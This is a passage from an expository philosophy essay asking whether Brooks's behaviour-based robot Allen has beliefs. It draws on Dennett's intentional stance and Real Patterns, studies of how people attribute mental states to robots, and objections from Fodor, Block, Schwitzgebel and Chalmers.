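- Allen steers in the direction of the pull towards its goal plus the pushes from obstacles.
- The pull ends when the distance counted at the wheels matches the goal.
- During a movement, Allen ignores every new command except the halt signal.

These rules correctly predict what happens in all three rows of the table, including the one where the recipe failed. They also predict that Allen can get stuck in front of a long flat wall. The belief that there is a way through explains why the robot drove up to the wall, but not why it then stood still, since an agent that wanted to get past would immediately look for a way round. The engineer can therefore predict single movements better from the design stance, using a description hardly longer than the visitor's.

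Her rules still contain the word "goal", and Dennett would ask what justifies it. He compares such words to loans of intelligence. A theorist who calls something a signal or a command takes out a loan, because she assumes there is something intelligent enough to interpret it. The theorist repays the loan by showing how a mechanism without any understanding does that interpreting.

Brooks uses mental terms freely when he describes his robot Allen. He writes that the second layer generates a "desire" to head in a random direction, and that the top layer has to watch what happens in the world to understand what the lower layers are doing. In the diagram, the desire is a heading that Wander sends to Avoid, and the watching consists of adding up readings from the wheels. No module has to contain something that understands the signals, so an engineer can replace every mental term with a description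 of the wiring.

Ascribing beliefs is still useful to her in two ways that McCarthy lists. First, it can help her find a fault. If Allen keeps driving up to a wall, she can suppose that it thinks there is a way through, and so check the module that supplies the goal, then the sonar readings the goal is based on, rather than the motors. Second, it can help her compare robots. The 1985 and 1986 versions of Allen have different modules and force laws, but both try to reach distant places without touching anything, much as the same three beliefs fit many kinds of thermostat. The comparison is rough, because the older force law makes the robot retreat from some obstacles that the newer one would steer it around.

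Allen therefore passes Dennett's test easily for the visitor but barely, if at all, for the engineer. These results don't contradict each other, because Dennett's 1971 definition makes being an intentional system relative to someone's strategy. But they leave open whether the visitor has found a pattern that the engineer would miss or has merely settled for less information.

The gap between them narrows when each belief supports more predictions. From Allen's belief that it has arrived, we can predict little except that it will stop and search again. We can predict more from a belief about location in Toto, a robot with a landmark map. Suppose Toto is at corridor A but has mistaken it for the similar-looking corridor E, and somebody can send it to any of ten other landmarks. From its false belief that it is at E, we can predict ten first moves, one for each destination, and some of them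 will be wrong turns. To get the same predictions from the wiring, an engineer would have to trace a spreading signal through the map ten times. Brooks, who had access to the wiring, writes that Toto's nodes become more active if they "believe" that they correspond to the robot's current place.

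## What people mean when they say a robot believes something

Brooks puts quotation marks around "believe" when he writes about Toto's nodes, while a visitor who says that Allen thinks the way is clear probably leaves them out. Neither choice reveals much about what the speaker thinks is happening inside the robot, so researchers have run experiments to find out.

Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, separate four questions that this research often runs together. For the visitor and Allen, they are:

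- Does ascribing beliefs to Allen help her predict what it will do?
- Does Allen have beliefs?
- Does she think that Allen has beliefs?
- Which mental states does she ascribe to it?

People can attribute a mental state to something without thinking it really has one. For example, someone watching a cartoon understands that Donald Duck is chasing two chipmunks because he is angry about his stolen popcorn. She attributes anger to him and expects the chase to continue, but she doesn't think a drawing can be angry.

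Thellman and Ziemke cite a 2012 brain-imaging study by Chaminade and colleagues as one example of confusion. People played rock, paper, scissors against a human, a humanoid robot and a random number generator. The experimenters told them the robot was intelligent and had a strategy for winning. Two brain regions associated with thinking about other minds responded only to the human, and Chaminade and colleagues concluded that the players had not adopted the intentional stance towards the robot. But the experimenters had manipulated what the players believed about their opponent's nature. A player who is sure the robot has no mind can still reason that it wants to win and expects her to choose rock again.

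Asking people directly has the same problem. Thellman and Ziemke cite work by Fussell and colleagues in which people described a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then denied that it had a mind. In another study, Fiala and colleagues let people say either that a robot "identified" the location of a box or that it "knew" the location, and people preferred "identified". If the questionnaire had offered only "knew", some of them might have agreed that the robot knew.

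### Tracking what a robot has seen

Thellman and Ziemke recommend measuring predictions instead, preferably with a false-belief task. In the standard version, a person sees an object in one place and leaves before somebody moves it. An onlooker who expects her to search in the old place must be relying on what she believes, because the object is no longer there. A true belief makes a weaker test, since the onlooker could predict her search just from knowing where the object is.

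In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) adapted this task for a robot. Sixty people watched videos of a humanoid robot facing two baskets. An experimenter put a ball in the left basket, drew a curtain in front of the robot and silently moved the ball to the right basket. Someone then asked the robot where the ball was, and an eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms the viewers looked at before it pointed.

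With a blackout curtain, 11 of the 13 people who looked at either arm in advance chose the left one, as if the robot had missed the move. With a transparent shower curtain, 4 of 10 did, which is close to chance. The robot had no working vision, so these results show only what viewers assumed about it. They also come from only 23 of the 60 viewers, since the rest didn't look at either arm in advance.

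The same viewers then watched the robot unexpectedly point to the ball despite the blackout curtain, or to the empty basket despite the transparent one. Their correct predictions rose from 26 percent on the first trial to 69 percent on the fifth. Thellman and Ziemke take this as evidence that people can adjust to a robot's unfamiliar senses. However, the viewers could also have improved without considering what the robot believed, by learning that one robot always pointed to the ball and the other always pointed to the empty basket.

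Another experiment used the same videos and varied only what people knew about the robot. Before each of three trials, 32 people read a sentence about the robot's senses, for example that it could see through things that are opaque to humans. Another 33 people read nothing. The informed viewers predicted correctly 24 times out of 38 (63 percent), and the others 16 times out of 36 (44 percent). This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.106), although the information did help significantly in the trial with the blackout curtain.

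Thellman and Ziemke have too little data to support even their cautious conclusion that telling people about a robot's senses might not help them much. The 65 viewers saw 195 trials in total but made only 74 usable predictions, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

The results suggest how attributing beliefs to Allen could mislead someone. A visitor standing behind a glass door may assume the robot has noticed her because she can see it, but its sonar would detect only the glass. She would be using the intentional stance correctly, but with the wrong idea of what the robot can perceive.

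### Showing people the robot's priorities

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) found that people did not use fewer mental terms for a robot when they could see how it worked. They studied R5, a small tracked robot that searches for humans. R5 has six drives with different priorities, including roaming, avoiding nearby obstacles and detecting humans, and a higher-priority drive can interrupt a lower one. It is fairly similar to the layered robots, although its drives run inside a single planning program.

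Forty-five people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen with a researcher. For 23 of them, the video included a diagram in which each drive lit up as it became active. Everyone then answered questions such as what the robot's task was and why it stopped. A researcher who didn't know which video each person had watched scored the answers for accuracy.

| Measure | Video only (22 people) | Video with diagram (23 people) |
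|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the explanation (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 |

People who saw the diagram understood the robot much better, and more of them said that it was thinking, but they didn't rate it as noticeably more intelligent. The gain in understanding appeared again when 55 adults watched the real robot at a science centre with the diagram switched on or off. Wortham and Rogers report a comparable gain in *The Muttering Robot* when the robot spoke its choices of behaviour aloud. The result about thinking is less secure because it appeared in only one of the two experiments with the diagram, where 15 of the 23 people who saw the diagram said the robot was thinking, compared with 8 of the 22 who didn't see it.

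If the result holds up, it counts against the idea that only people who don't know how a robot works say it thinks. It doesn't show that R5 has a mind. The diagram's labels, such as "Sleep" and "Detect Human", may have encouraged people to use mental language, and a display that changes while the robot moves may simply look like thinking.

R5 was the same in both videos, so it was either thinking in both or in neither. The difference between 36 and 65 percent must come from what viewers saw on the screen and how they understood the question.

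### Ascribing beliefs without rationality

The most developed questionnaire on the subject, the InStance test, presents 34 scenarios with the humanoid robot iCub, each in three photographs. People move a slider between a mental and a mechanical description of each scenario. In one, a girl points at a ball and iCub gives it to her. The two descriptions are that iCub understood that she wanted the ball and that it tracked her hand movements. The test scores each slider position from 0 to 100 and averages the scores.

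Datteri (2026) argues in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that tests like this capture only half of the intentional stance. The questionnaire measures at most whether people ascribe beliefs and desires to iCub, not whether they expect it to act rationally on them. Datteri also doubts that the two descriptions contrast as intended, because a robot that tracks a hand arguably has an internal state about the hand.

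His main example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Two observers agree that it wants to recharge and believes that its battery is low and that the docking station is in the kitchen. One expects it to do whatever is most rational given those beliefs and that desire. The other expects it to follow a rule: if it wants to recharge and believes that the station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room. Both predict that it will turn towards the kitchen. But the second observer can add rules that have nothing to do with rationality, for instance that under certain conditions the robot makes a complete turn and stops.

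The difference matters for Allen's retreat, where a visitor who expects rational behaviour will wrongly predict the robot's next movement. Another visitor might ascribe the same belief that the way is clear, but add that Allen always finishes a retreat before acting on anything new, and she would predict the movement correctly. She still talks about beliefs, but connects them to behaviour as an engineer would. Datteri suggests that this may be a "mentalistic design stance" that Dennett doesn't explicitly discuss.

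An observer can also treat a system as rational without attributing mental states to it. Datteri cites the psychologist John Anderson, who predicts behaviour by specifying a system's goal, environment and limitations, and then working out what would be optimal. An observer could use this method to predict that Allen will take a short way round a chair, without having any opinion about what Allen believes.

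It's harder to avoid assuming rationality when choosing which beliefs to ascribe. Dennett's method starts from what a system ought to believe, and Datteri accepts that an assumption of rationality plays a part at this step. The second visitor may therefore rely on that assumption when she decides that Allen believes the way is clear, even if she predicts the next movement without it. Datteri offers no data on whether ordinary people reason like her.

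He does suggest a way to collect some. In 1995 Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-old infants a ball that curved around an obstacle to reach its goal. They then removed the obstacle. The infants were more surprised when the ball repeated the curve than when it went straight, although they had seen only the curve before. The comparison group had watched the ball curve for no reason. An experimenter could show adults a robot like Allen going round a chair, take the chair away and measure what they expect. This would test only a narrow notion of rationality, that a rational agent takes the shortest path that avoids obstacles.

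### What a speaker is committed to

Thellman and Ziemke hold that a person can ascribe mental states to a robot without taking a position on whether those states are real. Datteri notes that the InStance test can't distinguish people who really believe that iCub wants something from people who find it useful to treat it that way. In an earlier analysis, published in 2025, he asked what it takes to ascribe a belief to a robot.

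Ascribing a belief to a robot can't consist in saying that the robot has it, because people say things they don't mean and form opinions they never express. It can't consist in outward behaviour either, for much the same reason. He therefore proposed that to ascribe a state to a robot is to believe that the robot is in it. On this definition, a visitor who ascribes a belief to Allen believes that Allen has it. She can say "Allen believes the way is clear" non-literally, but it isn't clear what it would be to hold a belief non-literally.

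This leaves several things she might have in mind when she says the sentence. The labels in the table are his, and the examples apply them to Allen:

| Position | What is behind the sentence "Allen believes the way is clear" |
|---|---|
| Realism | She thinks Allen has this belief. |
| Eliminativism | She thinks Allen has no such belief, and says the sentence for some other reason. |
| Reductionism | She thinks some non-mental fact makes the sentence reasonable, for example that the halt wire is silent. |
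| Fictionalism | She thinks Allen believes it in a story that she and a child are making up. |
| Agnosticism | She has no opinion about whether Allen has the belief. |
| Instrumentalism | She assumes that Allen has the belief in order to predict what it will do. |

A person can hold some of these positions together. The visitor playing with the child may also be convinced that robots have no beliefs. Instrumentalism is compatible with all the others, because a person can assume something without believing it. A mathematician, for example, can assume a premise to see what follows while doubting that it is true.

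The disagreement with Thellman and Ziemke is partly about the word "ascribe". They claim that people can ascribe beliefs to robots without thinking that robots have any. This is true if ascribing a belief includes assuming it for the sake of prediction, but not if it only means really thinking that the robot has it. Datteri's own 2026 paper uses the broader sense when it mentions "instrumental attributions".

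The disagreement is factual as well as verbal. Thellman and Ziemke write that they know of no evidence that people's views on whether a robot's mental states are real affect how they predict its behaviour. Hardly anyone has looked for such evidence, though, and the views might matter in some cases. If the halt wire came loose while Allen was facing a wall, the reductionist in the table would say that Allen now believes the way is clear, because the wire carries no signal. A realist who thinks Allen has seen the wall would say that Allen doesn't believe this. The two could then expect different movements.

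### One journey, three explanations

A platform described by Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, is designed to vary the explanation while keeping the behaviour constant. It uses a simulated wheeled robot in a bookshop and a small house. A language model lets the robot answer questions about what it is doing in one of three styles. On the way to the wellness shelf, for instance, it can report:

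- in mental terms, that it believes it knows where it is going;
- in terms of purpose, that the goal of the movement is to reach the shelf;
- in mechanical terms, that it is sending a particular velocity command.

The program stores entries labelled beliefs, each with a content, a source and a degree of confidence. Pisaneschi and colleagues say that this is a way to organise information and not a claim that the robot has a mind. They propose showing people a video of a task, either silent or with one of the explanations, and comparing the mental states that people ascribe to the robot. Filming the task both from above and from the robot's viewpoint would test whether perspective also affects what people ascribe.

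The results section of the March 2026 paper consists of sample conversations with the robot, which no participants judged.

Judging by the samples, the explanations need work before an experiment could isolate the effect of wording. The mental version sometimes adds information, such as the robot's 95 percent confidence in its position. It also includes made-up claims. When a user remarked that the robot looked dirty, the robot replied that it noticed it needed a wash, although none of the listed categories of stored belief covers dirt. One mechanical report gives the target's coordinates as if they were speeds. If viewers responded differently to the two versions, the extra information or the errors could be the cause, rather than the mental vocabulary.

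With better explanations, researchers could use the platform to measure how much a robot's description of itself changes what people say about it, and whether the change makes their predictions more accurate or only makes them more confident. Suppose that after the mental explanation, 80 percent of viewers agreed that the robot believed it was near the shelf, but after the mechanical one, only 30 percent did. The two majorities would disagree about the same robot on the same journey, so they couldn't both be right, and surveying more viewers wouldn't show which one was.

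Thellman and Ziemke quote a relevant remark by the psychologist Fritz Heider. If a man believes that the lines in his palm foretell his future, we need to take this belief into account to explain some of his actions, but this doesn't show whether the belief is true.

Successful prediction is better evidence about the robot itself. If people who ascribed beliefs to a robot predicted its behaviour much better than people who didn't, the behaviour would have to contain some regularity that the ascriptions captured. Whether that would be enough for the robot to have beliefs depends on whether having a belief requires more than being predictable in this way.

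## Whether the ascribed beliefs are real

Someone who treats Allen as an agent can usually predict where it will go, so her description must fit something about the robot. Philosophers disagree about whether that something is a belief. Brooks's remarks suggest that it isn't. In *Intelligence without Representation*, he describes his robots as collections of competing behaviours and adds that only an observer attributes a central representation or central control to them.

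### The argument from the observer

This remark is about representation and control, so it takes a further premise to reach a conclusion about belief. One way to spell out the argument is this:

1. No part of Allen has a state with a meaning of its own.
2. Allen has no central state that integrates its parts.
3. A robot needs at least one of these to have beliefs.
4. Therefore, Allen has no beliefs.
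5. People who watch Allen ascribe beliefs to it anyway, so those beliefs exist only in their way of describing it.

Anyone who thinks that Allen's position estimate represents where the robot is will deny premise 1. Premise 2 is hard to deny for Allen but easier to deny for Toto, which has a landmark map. Müller accepts that Brooks's robots lack central control, but he thinks they have "as much or as little representation as traditional AI". If he is right, Shakey's formulas have no meaning of their own either, and its central model is the only reason premise 3 allows that it might have beliefs.

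Most of the dispute is about premise 3. The philosopher Jerry Fodor would accept it and add a further requirement, because he took beliefs to be sentences stored in the inner language in which people think. Dennett denies it because he thinks the right pattern in a robot's behaviour can be enough for belief. Eric Schwitzgebel, who takes a belief to be a set of dispositions, also denies it.

Brooks hoped that his approach would eventually account for human intelligence. If human brains also worked without a central state or parts with meanings of their own, premise 3 would imply that people have no beliefs either, so the people watching Allen could not believe anything about the robot. A defender of the argument has to say that human brains have at least one of these features.

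The step from 4 to 5 also has a gap. Even if "belief" is the wrong word, the visitor may be describing a regularity that exists whether or not she observes it.

### Dennett's test for a real pattern

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is not one of its parts and may even lie in the empty air under the seat, but an engineer who knows where it is can predict when the chair will tip over. Other points can be defined just as precisely but are useless, such as Dennett's example of the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. He thinks beliefs, like centres of gravity, deserve to be taken seriously because they help us describe something that is really there.

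He explains what "really there" means with a rectangle of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produces five black bars, and then adds random errors. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The sender can instead write "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" and list the errors. This message is much shorter when there are few errors, but enough errors make it longer than the dot-by-dot list. The pattern is then no longer there, even though the same program printed the picture.

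By this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete record, whether or not anyone notices the pattern. If someone converted a moderately noisy picture into a string of letters and digits, a reader would probably see no order in the string, but the shorter description would still exist.

### A thousand headings

In a made-up example of the test, someone records the heading of the robot Allen at 1,000 moments. Allen has eight possible headings, so each takes 3 bits and the complete record takes 3,000 bits.

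A visitor then proposes the rule that Allen wants to reach the far point without touching anything, believes there are objects where its sonars detect them, and does what makes sense given both. Suppose this rule takes 200 bits to write down and predicts 900 of the headings correctly. Each of the 100 exceptions takes another 13 bits: 10 to identify the moment (since 2¹⁰ is 1,024) and 3 to give the actual heading. The total is 200 + 1,300 = 1,500 bits, half the length of the complete record, so the visitor has found a real pattern.

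She could have been wrong much more often, up to 215 times, and her description would still be slightly shorter than the record, at 2,995 bits. One more exception would bring it to 3,008 bits, which is not shorter than the record.

The calculation assumes that the recipient of the description already knows what the sonars detected at each moment. Without those readings, he couldn't work out any heading from the rule. The 1,500 bits therefore measure what he still needs to know about the headings once he knows the surroundings. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity is a measure of this kind. It is the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another, and the philosopher Manolo Martínez and a co-author base a criterion for real patterns on it.

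The figure of 200 bits also depends on both people already understanding words like "wants" and "believes". Dennett discusses a similar trick in a footnote, where somebody names one of the dot pictures "F" and sends only that letter. He points out that a system with a name for every possible picture would need names as long as the complete records. It is fairer to leave the meanings of "wants" and "believes" out of the count, because people already use these words to describe many other agents.

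### Rules that name no beliefs

The engineer's three rules about forces, wheel counts and ignored commands predict Allen better than the visitor's rule does, and they mention no beliefs. Suppose that they take 300 bits and leave 30 exceptions:

| Description | Rules | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | none | none | 3,000 bits |
| Beliefs and desires | 200 bits | 100 × 13 = 1,300 bits | 1,500 bits |
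| Wiring | 300 bits | 30 × 13 = 390 bits | 690 bits |

The visitor's pattern is still real by Dennett's test, which requires only that a description be shorter than the complete record, even if a still shorter one exists. He imagines two gamblers who bet on the next item in a series. One uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, and the other uses a complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both get rich if they allow for their errors when choosing odds.

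But the test is too weak to show that the visitor's pattern is a pattern of *beliefs*. The lectern that stays put for 1,000 moments also has a short description, whether or not that description includes a belief about the centre of the world. The regularity is real, but mentioning a belief adds nothing to it. *Real Patterns* therefore also needs Dennett's older point that ascribing beliefs to a lectern doesn't help us predict anything new.

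Attributing beliefs may be useful when one description covers many machines. Suppose ten robots do Allen's job with ten different sets of wiring. The visitor's rule applies to all of them, so she writes it once, while the engineer needs ten sets of rules. To reproduce every heading, the engineer still needs fewer bits. He needs 10 × 690 = 6,900, while the visitor needs 200 for the rule and 13,000 for its exceptions, or 13,200 in total. If a rough account without the exceptions is enough, the visitor needs 200 bits and the engineer 3,000. Dennett allows for both purposes, reproducing every detail and capturing only the main pattern.

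In his most striking example, a rule that doesn't mention beliefs gives perfect predictions but takes too long to be practical. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, every square of a grid is on or off. At each step, a square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a square with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other square goes off or stays off. Some groups of squares act like moving objects, including a five-square "glider" that travels diagonally. In principle, one could use such objects to build a chess-playing computer out of about ten trillion squares. Anyone could predict its next move exactly by applying the rule to every square through a few hundred thousand steps, but it would be far quicker to work out the best move and expect the computer to make it.

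Dennett's critic Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to describe people so much better than beliefs and desires do that we will stop attributing them. Dennett replies that a description of someone's neurons may be too long to be worth using. Allen is at the other extreme, because the engineer can use her rules about as easily as the visitor can attribute beliefs. Something like Churchland's prediction has therefore already come true for Allen, at least among people who have the diagram.

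A description that doesn't mention beliefs may still contain something that corresponds to them. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of one of Dennett's books, mentions a technique for building the smallest model that predicts a signal as well as possible. The goal is to reproduce the signal's statistics rather than one exact record. Two past sequences count as the same state if they support the same predictions about what comes next. Nobody puts beliefs into such a model, but in a model of Allen, one state might occur just when we would say the robot thinks it has arrived.

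*Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how realist Dennett's account is, and proposes a stricter criterion. Under this criterion, a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having it. A program that interprets Allen as believing it has arrived could be very short, since it only has to check whether the wheel count is close enough to the stored goal. It is hard to see what a program for the lectern's belief about the centre of the world could check.

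### Two patterns in one robot

Dennett accepts that two observers can find different real patterns in the same behaviour. In his example, two people both predict a woman called Ella well over the years, but ascribe somewhat different beliefs to her. Their predictions sometimes differ, even about the most serious decisions, and each treats the other's successes as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which beliefs she really has.

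Donald Davidson, a philosopher whose views are close to Dennett's, treats such differences as harmless. He compares two good interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Dennett objects that two interpretations of Ella can lead to different predictions, whereas the two scales never do.

Two visitors can ascribe opposite beliefs to Allen and still expect the same movement, as when it retreats from a person who has already left. One visitor says that the robot hasn't noticed the person leave. The other says that it has noticed, but always finishes a retreat before doing anything else. An engineer might say that the second visitor is right, because the sonar map already shows the empty space. The engineer's answer relies on what is inside the robot as well as how it behaves, so it assumes that inner facts can decide what something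 believes.

### Whether Brooks and Dennett agree

Readers often treat Brooks and Dennett as holding similar views. In the course notes *Brooks*, Rapaport (2003) equates the intentional stance with Brooks's claim that representations appear only "in the eye or mind of the observer". The blog post *Brooks and a robot having a hug* (2013) compares Brooks's remark about the observer with Dennett's Multiple Drafts model of consciousness, in which no single place in the brain brings everything together.

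They do agree that the mechanism behind coherent behaviour need not include a central controller. Dennett also says that a thinker can follow a rule that isn't written down inside it, just as a bird's wing works without containing the principles of aerodynamics.

They seem to disagree about whether what the observer finds is real. Dennett rejects the view, which he attributes to the philosopher Richard Rorty, that the pattern of belief is only in the eyes of the beholders. Rorty, as Dennett presents him, could say that people who ascribe beliefs merely encourage one another to think that they are predicting well. Dennett replies that astrologers also see elaborate patterns, but people have become rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them. Ascribing beliefs does better than chance, which mutual encouragement can't explain.

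If Allen runs all night in an empty laboratory, the short description of its headings exists whether or not anybody ever looks at them, so Dennett would say that the pattern is there all night. Brooks's remark, taken literally, implies that there is no coherent pattern that night, because it places the pattern itself "in the eye of an observer" and the laboratory has no observer.

On a more generous interpretation, Brooks may have meant only that observers wrongly infer a central mechanism from behaviour that really is coherent. Dennett could accept that claim about engineering, but it would no longer support the conclusion that Allen's beliefs are only a way of talking. According to Dennett's Multiple Drafts model, human brains also have no central place where everything comes together. Dennett still thinks that people have beliefs, so he can't deny that Allen has them merely because it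 has no such place.

### Fodor's stored sentences

Fodor would say that we learn too little about the source of behaviour from a successful description of it. As Dennett presents Fodor's view, beliefs are real only if the pattern we see dimly in people's behaviour also exists, more clearly, as formulas in the brain. Other processes then blur the pattern by introducing slips and accidents. The program that printed the dot pictures likewise produces perfect bars first and then adds errors.

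Fodor's view fits Shakey well. When Shakey's theorem prover derives a plan from the sentence that the box is in room R2, that sentence helps cause the robot to go there. Nothing in Allen has this causal role for "the way is clear", so Fodor's view implies that Allen doesn't believe the way is clear, however well the visitor predicts its behavior.

Dennett replies that a clear pattern doesn't need a clear source. He made another set of dot pictures without printing any bars. A program scattered black dots so that they were densest around five evenly spaced columns, with blurred edges between light and dark. It then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line and gave all three the colour that most of them had. This produced sharp edges, although the program had no instruction to draw them. The edges were sometimes a dot or two out of place, so a careful observer could tell these pictures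 from the earlier ones. Still, "five black bars" was a good short description of both sets.

Allen's path round a person similarly results from many small additions of forces, and no module contains the instruction to go round her. Dennett and Churchland also suggest that human beliefs look so definite because people express them in separate words. Allen has no words, so the definiteness of "Allen believes the way is clear" presumably comes from the visitor's English.

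This reply shows that an orderly pattern could have an explanation other than stored sentences. As Dennett acknowledges, stored sentences may still be the right explanation for people.

### Block's list and Peacocke's remote body

The philosopher Ned Block argues that behaviour is not enough, but he does not require internal sentences either. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he imagines a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Only a finite number of conversations could be typed in that time, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the second speaker's replies make sense. When somebody types a sentence, the machine picks a conversation on the list that begins with that sentence and types the next line. After the person replies, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

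The machine could respond sensibly to anything, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever remark beforehand. He extends the idea to a robot by supposing that its senses register only finitely many differences, so that programmers could also list its possible experiences and the right response to each.

Such a list would be extremely long even for a robot like Allen. If each of twelve sonars could report one of eight distances, there would be 8¹², or about 69 billion, possible maps. At one map per second, ten seconds would allow about 2 × 10¹⁰⁸ possible sequences. Block needs the machine only as a counterexample, so it doesn't matter to his argument that nobody could build it.

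His claim is about intelligence, by which he means roughly the possession of thought or reason, but it extends easily to belief. A list-driven copy of Allen would go around people exactly as Allen does. Its headings could be described just as briefly, so Dennett's test can't distinguish the two robots, even though the copy contains only an enormous uncompressed record.

Block describes Martians who behave like us and trade with us but process information very differently, and he says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. In his view, only certain kinds of inner process rule out intelligence. Allen's process isn't of the kind he describes, because Brooks never worked out in advance what the robot should do about a particular chair in a particular place. Block also suggests that intelligence needs a certain richness of processing, which Allen may well lack. This richness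 perhaps involves general principles of learning and problem solving, but Block admits he can't say exactly what it is.

In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke imagines a human body that a computer on Mars controls by radio. The computer looks up what a typical person would do given the body's history and current sensory input. Treating this body as an agent would work as well as treating a person as one, but it seems wrong to say that the body has the beliefs ascribed to it.

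The lookup matters for the same reason as in Block's example. The distance to Mars can't matter, because a computer elsewhere in the laboratory ran Allen's modules, and moving it on board would hardly have given the robot beliefs. Remote control raises a separate problem about who has the beliefs. If Brooks steered Allen round people with a joystick, the visitor could predict its path by ascribing to it the belief that the way was clear, and the pattern she relied on would be real even though the belief was Brooks's. Dennett could reply that she should ascribe the belief to whatever system produces the behaviour, which here includes Brooks, but she would have to look beyond the robot's movements to find out what that system was.

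### Belief as a set of dispositions

Schwitzgebel's account answers some of these objections because it requires more than outward behaviour. On his view, a person believes something to the extent that she has the dispositions to act, feel and reason that we associate with believing it, whatever mechanism underlies them. If Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge, she is disposed to look there when she wants one, to say so if someone asks, to feel surprised if the shelf is empty, and to conclude that she needn't go to the shop.

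Many people have only some of these dispositions, and Schwitzgebel calls it "in-between believing" when there is no simple answer to whether someone believes something. Allen has a few of the behavioural dispositions that go with believing the way is clear. But it would never say so, nothing suggests that it would feel surprised at a closed door, and it can't use the supposed belief to conclude anything about tomorrow's route. On this account, "Allen believes the way is clear" describes a small part of what the same sentence describes in a person, and if the answer must be yes or no, it is probably no.

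Schwitzgebel can also use this to resist Block's example. If the list-driven machine has no feelings and makes no inferences, it lacks many of the relevant dispositions, no matter what it types.

Older dispositional accounts face the objection, which Block credits to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, that no mental state produces behaviour by itself. Someone who wants an ice cream will take the one she is offered only if she believes it is ice cream and not axle grease. The same is true of belief, as with Sydney and the fridge. This defeats any attempt to define a belief purely by movements. Schwitzgebel can accept the point, because he doesn't try to eliminate mental terms from the description and allows that a disposition may fail to show itself when other conditions interfere.

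### Two robots that behave alike

The disagreement is clearest when two robots behave identically. Suppose one has Allen's wiring. The other keeps all its information in one central store, including sentences such as CLEAR(AHEAD), and a theorem prover derives each movement from those sentences. (Layers can also contain sentences, as in LiSA, but a central store makes the contrast sharper.) In every trial, both robots take the same path at the same speed.

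| Account | Wired robot | Robot with stored sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from the observer | It has no beliefs | It may have beliefs, because it has a central state |
| Fodor | It has no beliefs | It has the belief if the stored sentence helps cause the movement |
| Dennett | It has the belief as far as the pattern goes | The same |
| Block and Peacocke | Their examples don't rule belief out, because the robot looks nothing up | The same |
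| Schwitzgebel | It has a few of the relevant dispositions | The same, and perhaps some dispositions to infer |

These answers depend on what "behave alike" covers. If it covers only the trials so far, the robots may differ in what they would do next. An operator could warn the second robot about a wet floor by adding a sentence, but the wired robot could not take that sentence in. Dennett and Schwitzgebel can both credit the second robot with more beliefs because of this difference, whatever its sentences look like.

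To make the robots alike in every possible situation, a designer would have to prevent new sentences from entering the store and prevent its conclusions from affecting anything except the movements the wired robot would also make. The robots would still differ on Fodor's account, but not on Dennett's. But it is now harder to see why the sentences should matter so much, because their great advantage was that the robot could combine them with new information, and it no longer can.

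### Combining behaviour with mechanism

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues for working out what an AI system believes and wants from its inner workings, its behaviour and, where necessary, its surroundings. He contrasts this with the methods of Davidson and Dennett, who rely on behaviour. His approach is closer to that of David Lewis, who in 1974 posed the problem of working out a person's beliefs from all the physical facts about them.

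Chalmers observes that most theories of what an inner state represents appeal to information, use, or both. Information depends on the state's normal causes, and use depends on its effects. He writes that theories increasingly combine the two, because information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, while use handles those concepts better but often allows several interpretations.

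His example of the combination is a neural network that researchers trained on the board game Othello. They first trained a simple program, called a probe, to read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, which showed that the activity contained this information. They then altered the activity so that, according to the probe, a black piece became a white one, and the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This supports the claim that the network used the information, which the probe alone could not establish.

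An engineer could do the same with Allen. She would first check that the total in the Integrate module usually matches how far the robot has travelled. Then she would add half a metre to that total mid-journey and see whether the robot stopped half a metre short, as it should given its wiring. This would be good evidence for an inner state that guides the robot as a belief about its position would, although Allen stores no sentences. Chalmers says his approach needs no inner language.

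In the list-driven copy of Allen, the current place in the list also carries information about what has happened so far, but each response is a separate entry. To make the copy keep farther from people, an engineer would have to rewrite every entry that involves a person, whereas in Allen she could strengthen the obstacle forces once. This internal difference is a reason to treat the two robots differently, even though they behave identically and neither contains a formula.

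The approach's standard is easy to meet. Chalmers uses the term "generalized propositional attitudes" for states that represent something or aim at something without requiring a mind, and he thinks even a thermostat plausibly has them. The two robots that behave alike would both have them too. He sees the question of whether such states are *beliefs* as partly a dispute about words, since several notions may be close to the ordinary notion of belief.

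Behavioural evidence is still needed when the mechanism is known. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that explaining language models, whether through their attitudes or their mechanisms, depends on studying what the models do. The same holds for Allen. If a number in Integrate matched the distance perfectly but never affected a movement, we would have no reason to say that the robot believed it had arrived.

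## Whether one system can hold contradictory beliefs

When Allen goes around a person, a visitor can explain its path with one consistent set of beliefs. Allen's stop at the wall is harder to explain, because the robot drove up as if the way to its goal were open, but the obstacle forces held it back as if something solid were there. If the visitor ascribes both beliefs to Allen, she can't work out what it should do next, because no action makes sense if the way is both open and blocked.

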